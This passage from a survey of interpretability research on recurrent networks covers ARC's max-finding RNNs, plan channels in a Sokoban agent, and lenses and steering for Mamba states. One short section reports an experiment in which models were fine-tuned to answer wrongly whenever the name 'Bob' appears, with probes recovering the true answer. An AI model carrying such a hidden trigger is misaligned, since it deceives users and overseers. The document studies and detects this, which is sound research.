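The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less even weights. The difference between its two scores is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions contains the point $(x_0, x_1)$. In four regions, ARC checked that the difference between $a_0$ and $a_1$ can't change the answer. The line $x_0 = x_1$ runs through the other two, where a perfect network would need $a_0 = a_1$. In those two regions, the trained network's coefficients agree to about 1 part in $2^{11}$ (2,048).

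Errors therefore occur only when the two numbers differ by less than about a two-thousandth of their size. On the plane of possible inputs, these pairs fill two thin wedges along the line where the numbers are equal, with a combined angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. The test numbers come from independent normal distributions with mean zero, so every direction on the plane is equally likely. The expected error rate is that angle divided by the full circle of $2\pi$ radians, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured.

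ARC's analysis of the 32-parameter network takes the same approach, but uses approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region separately. The analysis also led to an improved, hand-built network with 99.99 per cent accuracy. ARC says it more or less fully understands the trained network, but is less sure of this than for the smallest network.

### How two units hold a running maximum

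In the 432-parameter network, ARC could explain only some of the units. Units 2 and 4 form a nearly isolated pair. After rescaling, their approximate updates are

$$u_2 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 + u_4), \qquad u_4 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x - u_2 - u_4)$$

with the old values on the right-hand side. Here are their values for the inputs −1, 3, 1, 5 and 2:

| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
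| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The sum is the largest number so far, or zero if none has been positive. Unit 2 holds the maximum as of the previous step, and unit 4 holds the amount, if any, by which the newest number exceeds it. Unit 2 adds that amount one step later. This works because $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ equals the larger of $a$ and $b$. ARC derived this from the weights, so it holds for every input, up to the error in the approximation, whereas a pattern found in traces might fail on new sequences.

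Units 6 and 7 use this pair to make comparisons. Unit 7 computes the running maximum minus the newest number, which is 5 − 2 = 3 at the last step of the example. Unit 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the newest. Without the 5, the maximum is 3, so unit 6 is 3 − 2 = 1. The difference between the two units shows that the 5 was the largest number. Unit 1 leaves out the number one place further back. These features are useful because when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second largest.

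ARC used this idea to build a network that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn, and it reached 99 per cent accuracy. But that network has 22 hidden units, so the trained network, which has only 16, can't use exactly the same design. Most of the trained network's other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC hasn't matched them to units in the handmade network. The small errors in the approximate weights also matter more as the analysis moves to more complex units.

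### What would count as a full explanation?

ARC treats an explanation as a way of estimating the network's accuracy from its weights. This mechanistic estimate must be derived from the network's structure rather than from its performance on examples. ARC judges the estimate by two standards.

One compares the estimate with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat for a small network. A run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which a modern computer can do easily, and give an estimate with a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. ARC's analysis easily beats sampling for the 10-parameter network and roughly matches it for the 32-parameter one. ARC has set matching it for the 432-parameter network as a challenge, and would consider success a major breakthrough. To rule out a lucky guess,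 ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks.

The stricter standard is surprise accounting, which ARC's Jacob Hilton discussed in a 2024 post. It measures in bits how many unexplained coincidences an explanation relies on, and adds any surprise that remains in the network's accuracy. Checking a sign costs one bit, because a random sign would be right half the time. For the smallest network, the costs are:

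| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of ten weights and the sizes of four | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in $2^{11}$ in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

An explanation is complete if this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. ARC doesn't measure that number and says only that 40 bits *plausibly* matches it, so even the best-understood network meets the standard by judgement rather than proof. Under this standard, checking every case is not enough for larger networks. The 432-parameter network has 16 units that can each be on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to $2^{160}$ patterns. Many can't occur, but a list of those that do could easily take more bits than the weights.

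An estimate of accuracy is a useful test of whether an explanation is complete, because an account that omits 11 of 16 units can't show when those units cause mistakes. But these standards arguably measure something other than understanding. The running maximum in units 2 and 4 is an explanation in the ordinary sense, although it gives no estimate of accuracy, and an algorithm might estimate accuracy very well through steps that no person could follow. ARC accepts part of this objection, and writes that its approach may not deserve the name "interpretability".

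Two readers have extended the analysis in replies to ARC's post on the forum LessWrong. One approximated the recurrent input to units 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variance, though closer to 95 per cent on some subsets. This reader hadn't examined ten of the other units or worked out how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

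The other reader found that the network was always right when all the inputs except the two largest were set to zero. This suggests that its errors come from interference by the smaller numbers. According to this reader, the hidden state moves along a spiral, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, indicates whether the largest number comes first or second.

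Another commenter asked for an estimate of accuracy based on this account, with the correlations derived from the weights instead of observed. The reader responded by working out which units are on at each step. Once that pattern is fixed, the whole computation is matrix multiplication, which is much easier to analyse. This is progress towards ARC's standard, but the replies don't include the estimate.

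### Reading plans in a network that plays Sokoban

The most detailed account of a much larger recurrent network describes one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has 1.29 million parameters, about 3,000 times as many as ARC's unsolved example. It follows a design that Guez and colleagues published in 2019, and it learned by trial and error from rewards, without a built-in model of the game.

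The network's three layers are LSTMs whose states have the same layout as the board. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one value for every square, so researchers can draw any channel as a map of the board. The same weights update every square from its neighbourhood, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own network of this design and looked for plans in its cell state. For every square, a linear probe predicted the direction in which the network would next push a box off it, or that it never would. A second probe predicted the direction from which the player would next arrive at the square. Probes that read only the 32 values at one square did far better than probes that read the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions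 usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the player wait for the first five steps, the predictions became more accurate as the network kept computing.

To test whether the network used these plans, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. They repeated the test with random vectors of similar size:

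| Layer changed | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, and their success varied greatly from one set to another. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the short route, whatever the added vector represents. The result for boxes in the third layer is the most convincing, because random vectors almost never produced it.

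Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on ordinary difficult levels. Changing the probe's prediction for a box changed the network's action accordingly in 49.3 per cent of cases, or 82.5 per cent if a success meant that *any* of the three alternative directions worked. For the player's own direction, the figures were 7.1 and 20.7 per cent. The player sometimes walked in circles before making an irreversible push, and its decoded plan changed 60 per cent faster during these detours. But they found no sign that the network held several plans at once and compared them, and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search in that sense.

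In their later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found such a comparison. They inspected all 96 channels directly and found that many could be read without a probe. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means that the network plans to push a box right from there. Different channels can show two possible routes at once. The earlier probe may have hidden this competition because it assigned each square a single direction.

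The weights between these channels show how the network builds a route. Suppose a box has to move three squares to the right. The input weights first activate the "right" channel at the box's square and at the square before the target. One set of recurrent weights then extends the route forwards, because a box pushed right from one square lands on the next. Another set extends it backwards from the target. Other weights allow turns, but they are weaker, so routes tend to continue straight. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.

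When two routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. Taufeeque and colleagues also multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, and a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. This result covers only one level, but the change followed directly from their account of the weights.

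They labelled 59 channels as containing routes and 37 as serving other purposes. To test this division, they erased each chosen channel's memory of the previous step but let the network recompute its value from the current input and the other channels. Doing this to the 59 route channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. A random set of 37 route channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference doesn't come only from the number of channels. The test removes only memory, so it can't measure how much the network depends on channels that it computes afresh at each step, such as those that represent the next move.

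Changing the channels directly also worked slightly better than using the probes. Changing the box channels made the player take an alternative action in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for the earlier box probe. Changing the channels that pass the next move to the output worked in 99.7 per cent of cases, which is unsurprising because those channels are so close to the final decision.

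The account also explains why the network usually takes the shorter of two routes, even though the activity in its channels does not reflect a route's length. The shorter route connects the box to the target first and then suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the player take a longer route. They argue that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. This argument depends on accepting the strength of a route's activity as an evaluation of the plan, even though it leaves out the penalty that training applied to each step.

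Taufeeque and colleagues say they only "partially reverse-engineer" the network. They could not label 21 of its 96 channels. The weights that extend routes often differ from the idealised pattern by a shift or an extra square, and their account of how the network estimates its future reward is a guess. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different starting weights, which makes the overall account more general but doesn't fill these gaps. The account also falls well short of ARC's standards, because it doesn't use the network's weights to derive the share of levels the network solves.

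## How are the states of current recurrent language models read?

Many current recurrent language models use state-space layers instead of LSTMs. In Mamba, the best-known design, each layer computes

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, $s_t$ is its state and $y_t$ is its output. The layer computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current input, so how much it forgets, writes and reads out depends on the token. $A_t$ multiplies each coordinate of the state by a number between 0 and 1, like an LSTM's forget gate. But the old state doesn't pass through a tanh and doesn't affect $A_t$ or $B_t$, so the update is linear in the state.

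Linear state updates make training faster. Two steps in a row give $s_2 = A_2A_1s_0 + A_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2$, which has the same form as one step. A computer can therefore combine steps in any grouping and process many parts of a text at once. The tanh in an LSTM prevents this.

It also limits what one coordinate can do. The LSTM unit built by hand above reversed the sign of its value at each straight quotation mark. A Mamba coordinate can only multiply its old value by a positive number and add an amount that doesn't depend on that value. No single choice of those two numbers reverses the sign of both positive and negative values, so a lower layer would first have to work out whether the mark opens or closes a quotation. Mamba-3, published in 2026, can also rotate the state, and a half-turn reverses the sign.

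Current recurrent language models have much larger states than LSTMs. The best *War and Peace* LSTM had a little over 700 units. At the usual settings, the state of a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters holds about 5.2 million numbers, in a 5,120 by 16 matrix for each of 64 layers. Mamba-2's state usually holds eight times as many.

This model also has a residual stream, a vector of 2,560 numbers at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. The stream starts afresh at each token, so earlier tokens can affect later predictions only through the recurrent states and a short convolution that holds the last few inputs. An LSTM has the same kind of bottleneck, but with a smaller state. Hybrid models remove this bottleneck. For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning combines Mamba-2 layers with attention layers, which can access earlier tokens directly. RWKV, xLSTM and DeltaNet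 are other recurrent designs with a fixed-size state.

Colouring a text by one coordinate, as researchers did with LSTM units, helps little with these models. The state has millions of coordinates, and $C_t$ changes the weight of each one at every token. A coordinate with a large value has no effect on the output where its weight is zero, and two large coordinates can cancel each other out.

### A lookup table that looks like noise

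A state can contain a complete record that is not visible in any single coordinate. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer Mamba networks on an artificial recall task. The network reads pairs of symbols such as *A 6 B 3 C 7*, then is given *B* again and must output *3*. To find the mechanism, they removed the layer's gating, decay and non-linear functions, so that the state is just the sum of everything the layer writes to it.

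With unlimited space, a network could store the pairs in a table with a column for each key and a row for each value. Suppose that every symbol has its own coordinate. The outer product $v k^\top$ then puts a 1 where the column for key $k$ meets the row for value $v$, and the state is the sum over all the pairs:

$$H = \sum_n v_n k_n^\top, \qquad Hq = \sum_n v_n\,(k_n^\top q)$$

The product $k_n^\top q$ is 1 if the stored key matches the query $q$ and 0 otherwise, so only the right value survives.

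For 1,024 symbols, this table needs more than a million entries. The trained networks compress it by giving the symbols vectors with fewer dimensions. These vectors are only nearly perpendicular, so each stored pair that doesn't match the query adds a little noise to the answer. The compressed state looks random when plotted as a grid of colours. Koren and colleagues made the table of pairs visible again by multiplying the state on both sides by matrices built from the network's weights, which map it back to the vocabulary.

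In this simplified network, the state's coordinates are unreadable because they depend on an arbitrary rotation. Rotating all the keys and queries together changes the numbers in the state but leaves every product $k_n^\top q$, and therefore every answer, unchanged, so there is no reason for training to favour one rotation over another.

The analysis also predicts how often recall succeeds. With $N_f$ pairs, $V$ symbols, value vectors of length $D$ and key vectors of length $N$, the probability is approximately

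$$p \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{aN_f + N}} - \sqrt{2\log V}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $a$ is 1 for a single query. For 16 pairs and 1,024 symbols, the formula gives about even odds when $N$ and $D$ are both 23, and about 98 per cent when both are 45. The accuracy of the trained networks followed this curve closely.

This study reads the recurrent state itself, and its explanation is unusually complete. But the projection worked because the researchers knew what the network had to store. A layer with all its usual parts followed the same curve only after the researchers roughly halved $a$ to fit the data. Pretrained Mamba-2 language models also recalled less accurately as the number of facts grew, and the model with the largest state did best. These results fit the theory, but they don't show that the pretrained models store facts in the same kind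 of table.

### Methods borrowed from transformers

Nobody knows in advance how a full language model stores information in its hidden state. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) therefore took three methods that already worked on transformers and tried them on Mamba and RWKV models with up to 7 billion parameters.

The tuned lens is one method of reading the residual stream. The simpler logit lens applies the model's final output matrix directly to an intermediate vector, as if every layer used the same coordinates. The tuned lens first applies a correction, trained for each layer to make the result match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In both Mamba and RWKV, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as in transformers. Mamba differed in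 that the lenses returned the word the model had just read at the earliest layers, because it uses the same matrix to turn words into vectors and vectors into words.

In another experiment, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever the name *Bob* appeared in the prompt. They trained linear probes on prompts containing *Alice*, which the models answered correctly. The probes still found the correct answer on the *Bob* prompts, where the models gave the wrong one. These probes also read only the residual stream.

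The researchers did apply the remaining method, steering, to the recurrent state. They took pairs of prompts, one ending in a desired answer and the other in an undesired one, and averaged the differences between their activations. Adding a multiple of this average to the residual stream changed the probability of the tested behaviours by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed. They then did the same with the recurrent state. This also steered the model, but steering the stream and the state together had less effect than the sum of the separate effects. The residual stream feeds the state, so the two changes probably overlap.

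Steering through the state needs only one intervention, whereas steering the residual stream usually means adding a vector at every token. For RWKV, the researchers subtracted the state after "Write in English" from the state after "Use French" and added half the difference to the model's state just before its reply. The model then told a story about dogs in French. This can't be attributed to the state's persistence alone, because the model also receives its own French words as input, the same feedback that complicated the clamping of the sentiment neuron.

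The later conference version, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025), also concludes that most of the methods work on recurrent models. The state-steering results show that a difference between two states can change behaviour, but don't show what a single state contains.

### A lens for the recurrent state

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, built a lens that maps a Mamba state to words. They adapted the Jacobian lens, which other researchers had developed for transformers. It measures how a small change inside the model affects its final layer.

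Suppose that one coordinate of the state in block $\ell$ changes slightly at token $t$. The final layer's vectors $z_u$ may then change at that token and at every later one. Their sum is $Z = \sum_u z_u$, and the derivative $\partial Z/\partial s_{\ell,t}$ gives the rate at which each coordinate of the sum responds to each coordinate of the state. The rates vary with the text and the position, so the lens averages them over many texts $x$ and positions $t$:

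$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\frac{\partial Z(x)}{\partial s_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying a recorded state by $J_\ell$ gives a vector in the coordinates of the final layer. The model's own normalisation and output matrix then turn that vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary.

A change in the state can affect the final layer through the layer's current output or through its next state. The total effect $g_t$ therefore satisfies a recurrence that runs backwards through the text:

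$$g_t = r_t + g_{t+1}A_{t+1}, \qquad r_t = \frac{\partial Z}{\partial y_t}\,C_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the effect through the current output. If a coordinate contributes equally to the output at every token and keeps 90 per cent of its value at each step, its total effect is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots$, or about ten times its immediate effect. If it keeps half, the total is twice the immediate effect. The full lens thus gives more weight to long-lasting coordinates. Wang and Reid also fitted a version that averages only $r_t$ and leaves out the layer's later states.

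Wang and Reid fitted the lenses on 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text, each cut to 128 tokens, and left out the first 16 positions and the last. They kept the model's weights fixed and used no labelled concepts, so the lens can't learn a property from labels as a probe can. But an average derivative may not describe any particular text well. For Mamba-2's residual stream, they compared exact derivatives at 200 positions in new passages. The average cosine similarity between these derivatives, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.03 at the first layer and 0.54 near the last. They didn't make the same comparison for the recurrent state.

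They tested the lenses on prompts that require the model to work out something the text doesn't mention. One prompt asks what lies across the northern border of the US state that is home to the Space Needle. The model should get to *Canada* by way of *Seattle*, which the prompt never names. For each unstated concept, they took the best rank it reached in any block's word list. They then counted how often that rank fell within the top $k$ words, for $k$ from 1 to 100, and averaged the results with $k$ on a logarithmic scale. The score is 1 if the best rank is always first and about 0.5 if it is always tenth.

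These are the scores for Mamba-2, with 2.7 billion parameters. The last column combines the outputs of the state and residual lenses after scaling them to equal length:

| Task | Residual stream, logit lens | Residual stream, tuned lens | Residual stream, Jacobian lens | Recurrent state, Jacobian lens | State and residual together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps of reasoning | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
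| Several languages | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The state lens did best on order of operations, where it scored 0.795 against 0.460 for the Jacobian lens on the residual stream. The tuned lens did better on the residual stream, scoring 0.666, so 0.13 is a fairer estimate of the state's advantage than 0.34. On typo correction the advantage is large whichever residual lens is used. On poetry the state lens scored only 0.101, and it still scored 0.049 after Wang and Reid shuffled the state's coordinates.

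For Mamba-2, the state lens beat every residual lens on all six tasks. It also beat the residual Jacobian lens on all six when the researchers searched only the middle half of the blocks. In the other Mamba models, the better of the two state lenses beat the residual Jacobian lens on four or five tasks. Adding the state and residual outputs beat the residual lens alone on at least five tasks in every Mamba model, so the state and the residual stream hold partly different readable information.

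### How long words remain readable

The state lens can also track one concept through a prompt. In block 28 of Mamba-2, it ranked *Seattle* first from the end of *Needle* to the last token. In the residual stream, *Seattle* dropped out of the top 100 in every block while the model processed "its northern border", then ranked first again at the last token. This is consistent with the state storing the city while the residual stream processes the current words.

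A question about emeralds gave the opposite result. The model had to work out that the emerald is the birthstone for May, then give the number of the month. It correctly answered 5, but *May* never entered the state lens's top 100 and appeared only in the residual stream, near the end of the prompt. Either the state didn't carry the month, or it carried it in a form that the lens couldn't read. Wang and Reid chose both prompts as illustrations, so the two results don't show which pattern is more common.

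For a more systematic measure, the researchers gave the models lists of 80 words, such as countries, surnames and cities, and counted how many earlier words appeared in the lens's top five in at least one block. Over the last quarter of each list, the average from the recurrent state was 7.5 words for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2, 5.9 for Mamba-3 and 3.1 for Nemotron. For Pythia, a transformer with 2.8 billion parameters, the average from the residual stream was 2.1.

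These numbers depend heavily on how many blocks the researchers read. For Mamba-1, the count was 0.3 with a small selection of blocks and 7.5 with all 63. Reading five words from each of 63 blocks gives 315 chances to match a word on the list. Some matches may be guesses about what comes next, because a model processing a list of cities should predict other well-known cities, including some already on the list. Counting similar words that were not on the list would help estimate how many matches are guesses. The models never had to repeat the words, so the counts measure how many words the lens can read rather than how many the model can recall.

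### Editing what the lens reads

To find out whether the models use this information, Wang and Reid tried to replace one concept with another. The lens gives a direction in the state for each word. If $a$ is the direction for the old word and $b$ the direction for the new one, both with length 1, then $x^\top a$ measures how much of the old word the state $x$ contains. The simplest edit moves that amount from $a$ to $b$:

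$$x' = x + (x^\top a)(b-a)$$

This goes wrong when $x^\top a$ is negative. If it is $-2$, for example, the edit subtracts $2b$ and adds $2a$, which pushes the state away from the new word. Their own method, sign-guarded steering, uses the absolute value $|x^\top a|$, so the edit always pushes from $a$ towards $b$. They compared it with coordinate exchange, an established method that swaps the amounts of the two words. Exchange also fails when the state already contains more of the new word than the old one, because swapping then reduces the new word's share.

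In a naming task, the model answered a question such as "Name a country". If it would have said *Canada*, the edit might replace *Canada* with *Brazil*, and it succeeded if *Brazil* reached the top five predictions. A harder task required the model to use the new concept. After an edit from *Brazil* to *Mexico* in a question about language, the answer should be *Spanish*. In the table, the researchers edited the state and the residual stream together, except in Pythia, which has no recurrent state:

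| Model | Naming, exchange | Naming, sign-guarded | Correct new answer, exchange | Correct new answer, sign-guarded | Named the new concept instead, sign-guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 19% | 96% | 6 of 90 | 4 of 90 | 55 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 34% | 99% | 7 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 37 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 28% | 93% | 6 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 74 of 90 |
| Nemotron | 21% | 100% | 15 of 90 | 1 of 90 | 73 of 90 |
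| Pythia | 61% | 75% | 5 of 90 | 2 of 90 | 72 of 90 |

Sign-guarded steering is very good at making a model output a chosen word, but it usually fails to make the model use that word in its reasoning. For example, the model outputs *Mexico* where the answer should be *Spanish*. The models were also weak at this reasoning task before any edit. Mamba-2 answered only 25 of the 90 original questions correctly, so it may not have learned many of the new answers either.

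Editing the recurrent state alone was enough for naming. In Mamba-2, sign-guarded steering succeeded in 258 of 335 trials, while random changes of the same size never succeeded. The size of the edit mattered a great deal. When the researchers held it to a small fixed amount, the new word moved up the ranking in 332 trials but reached the top five in only 49. They edited the state at every token of the prompt, and each edit persists, so the changes can build up.

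The best evidence that editing the state can redirect reasoning comes from Mamba-3. Sign-guarded steering of the state alone produced the correct new answer in 16 of 90 trials, compared with one without steering. In one trial, which used a question about noses, editing the state from *elephant* to *snake* changed the answer to *tongue*. Although reading the state and the residual stream together helps, editing both can make the results worse. When the researchers also edited the residual stream, the model answered *snake* instead, and none of the 90 trials produced the correct new answer.

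Removing concepts from Mamba-2's state had no visible effect. At each token, the researchers removed the lens directions that best described the state, up to ten of them, in all 33 blocks of the middle half of the model. Mamba-2 still gave all 37 of the answers it had originally got right. The state may still matter, because ten directions are a tiny part of it and the same information may exist elsewhere. But despite the high reading scores, this experiment gives no evidence that Mamba-2 depends on what the lens reads.

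### What Mamba forgets

A lens shows which words are readable at a given moment. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (Hossain, Logan and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of the whole text can be recovered from the final state. The researchers ran a passage through a frozen Mamba model, copied its final recurrent and convolutional states into a second Mamba model, the decoder, and trained the decoder to reproduce the passage. The decoder was not given the original text, so its output depended on the copied states and on what it had learned about language.

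The researchers trained a separate decoder for each passage length from 4 to 256 tokens. They scored each copy by how many words it shared with the original, where 100 is perfect. Copies from the 130-million-parameter model scored 98.6 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. Larger models generally did better on long passages.

They also calculated an omission rate for each kind of word, the share of its occurrences missing from the copy. In news text, numbers had the highest rate, at 50.8 per cent for the smallest model and 22.7 per cent for the one with 1.4 billion parameters. Names of organisations were also often lost, and more was lost from tweets in African American Vernacular English than from versions in standard American English. The kinds of word that the model lost most often tended to be rare in its training data.

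Hossain and colleagues interpret this as selective forgetting, but the decoder could also explain it. Because the decoder is a language model, it can use the surrounding words to fill in an *of* or *the* that the state has lost, but not to tell whether a missing number was 42 or 57. Numbers could therefore have the highest omission rate even if the state lost every kind of word equally. Separating the two explanations would require measuring how well the decoder predicts each word without the state.

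A failed copy also doesn't prove that the information is gone, so the scores are a lower limit on what the state contains. At the usual settings, the smallest model's recurrent state has about 590,000 numbers. A passage of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains at most about 4,000 bits, so the state has ample room for all of it. But the original model learned to predict the next token, not to keep a copy that another network could read.

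The results on position are unclear. The paper's text describes a bias towards recent tokens, with tokens at the beginning of a passage lost up to six times as often as those at the end, but the caption of the corresponding plot describes more errors at later positions.

### Does Mamba learn the same features as a transformer?

Sparse autoencoders instead learn a large dictionary of features and rewrite each activation as a combination of a few of them. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) compares 12,288 features from a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and 32,768 from a Pythia transformer with 70 million. Both sets came from the residual stream in the middle of each model, so the study provides no direct evidence about the recurrent state.

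The researchers ran both models over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and recorded the tokens on which each feature was active. For every Mamba feature, they found the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens where both are active divided by the number where at least one is. They report that 99.98 per cent of the Mamba features align strongly with a Pythia feature, and take this as support for the idea that different architectures learn the same concepts.

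The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. The researchers set the cut-off for "aligned" at a similarity of 0.35 after seeing that the scores ran from 0.234 to 0.411. Even the best-matched pair of features was active together on only 41 per cent of the tokens where either was active. Each score is also the best of 32,768 comparisons, and the researchers leave a baseline of random pairs to future work. Two unrelated features that were each active on 52 per cent of tokens would have an expected similarity of 0.35.

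Nagaraj and colleagues also examined the three Mamba features below the cut-off. One was active on the "External links" headings near the end of Wikipedia articles, and another on the slashes in web addresses. They suggest that such features trigger resets of the recurrent state. This is easy to test because a reset would appear as a sudden fall in $A_t$ at those tokens, but their data come only from the residual stream.

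### Amplifying a bottleneck

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, used measurements of a Mamba model's activity to improve its performance. In a model with 130 million parameters and 24 layers, several statistics stood out at layer 20, which they interpret as a point where too much information passes through too few parameters. They then found that 668 of that layer's 768 "subspaces" varied strongly in activity between inputs.

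Next, they set each of these subspaces to zero in turn and measured how much less accurately the model predicted the next token. They then multiplied the 435 subspaces that mattered most by 5 and another 155 by 2, without changing the model's weights. They report an average improvement of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks. The small Mamba model's accuracy rose from 84 to 92 per cent on one test of finding a fact in a long text.

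It isn't clear that the vector the paper calls an SSM hidden state is the recurrent state. It has 768 coordinates, the width of the model's residual stream, while the full recurrent state of one layer has about 24,600 numbers at the usual settings. The vector may be the layer's output, which is a summary of the state weighted by $C_t$.

Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. For the small Mamba model, the reported average improvement is 23.32 per cent, but the largest is 17.5 per cent, on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Both figures can't be right unless their units differ. In the comparison of steering targets, IFEval accuracy is 72.5 per cent with and without steering, so choosing the right layer and subspaces there avoids lowering accuracy but doesn't raise it.

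The name "bottleneck" is also doubtful, because 668 of 768 subspaces make up most of the layer. Mohan and colleagues further support their claim with a redesigned model, trained from scratch, that did better on several long-context tests. But the redesign combined seven changes, including new paths for sparse attention, and they did not test the changes separately, so the improvement could have come from a change unrelated to layer 20.

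## Is this area understudied, and why?

The complaint that researchers neglect recurrent networks dates back to at least 2015, but its meaning has changed. That year, Karpathy and colleagues wrote that "relatively little attention" had gone to the representations and predictions of LSTMs. They were comparing this with the work on designing such networks. One team had searched automatically through thousands of recurrent architectures, and others had varied the gates or the depth, but all of them judged the results only by the loss on a test set. The comparison did not involve transformers, which did not exist yet.

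Karpathy and colleagues named one close predecessor, the 2013 study by Hermans and Schrauwen. That was probably fair for LSTMs trained on real text, but research on other recurrent networks began much earlier. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Elman used principal component analysis in 1991 to follow a hidden state through a sentence, and the extraction of finite automata from recurrent networks dates back to 1992.

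More recent complaints compare recurrent networks with transformers. Much of the research on the inside of networks is now called mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a trained network's computations into algorithms that people can follow. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the vast majority of this research covers convolutional image models and two families of transformer text models, the BERT and GPT types. None of these is recurrent, but the criticism applies to every architecture outside these families, so it is only indirectly about recurrent networks.

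Barez and colleagues come closer to a claim about hidden states. They write that models such as Mamba and RWKV raise questions that studies of transformers have not addressed, including how a recurrent state stores and updates information and how to trace a cause across many updates. They also ask whether recurrent states show superposition, where a vector holds more features than it has coordinates by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

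Studies of transformers could hardly have settled these questions, since a transformer has no recurrent state. Some studies of recurrent networks have made a start. Koren and colleagues decoded a compressed lookup table, a form of superposition, in small Mamba networks, and Lakretz and colleagues followed grammatical number through an LSTM's gates from subject to verb. Neither result explains the state of a full-sized current language model, so the questions are still largely open for those models.

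### Has anyone counted the papers?

There seems to be no published count of interpretability papers by architecture. The nearest candidates measure other things.

*From Insights to Actions* (2024) draws on 185,384 publications centred on the two main language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2023. It also surveys 138 researchers and analyses 556 papers more closely. The paper studies how much interpretability work influences the rest of the field, rather than which networks that work examines. The period would suit a count by architecture well, because LSTMs were still common at the start and transformers dominated by the end.

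*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports that a Web of Science search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 papers from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. These numbers are far too small to represent the whole field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain that many relevant papers never use the term, and that much of the research appeared on blogs and forums, which such databases do not cover. Such a count would be especially misleading for recurrent networks, because most of the LSTM studies came out before the term was widely used.

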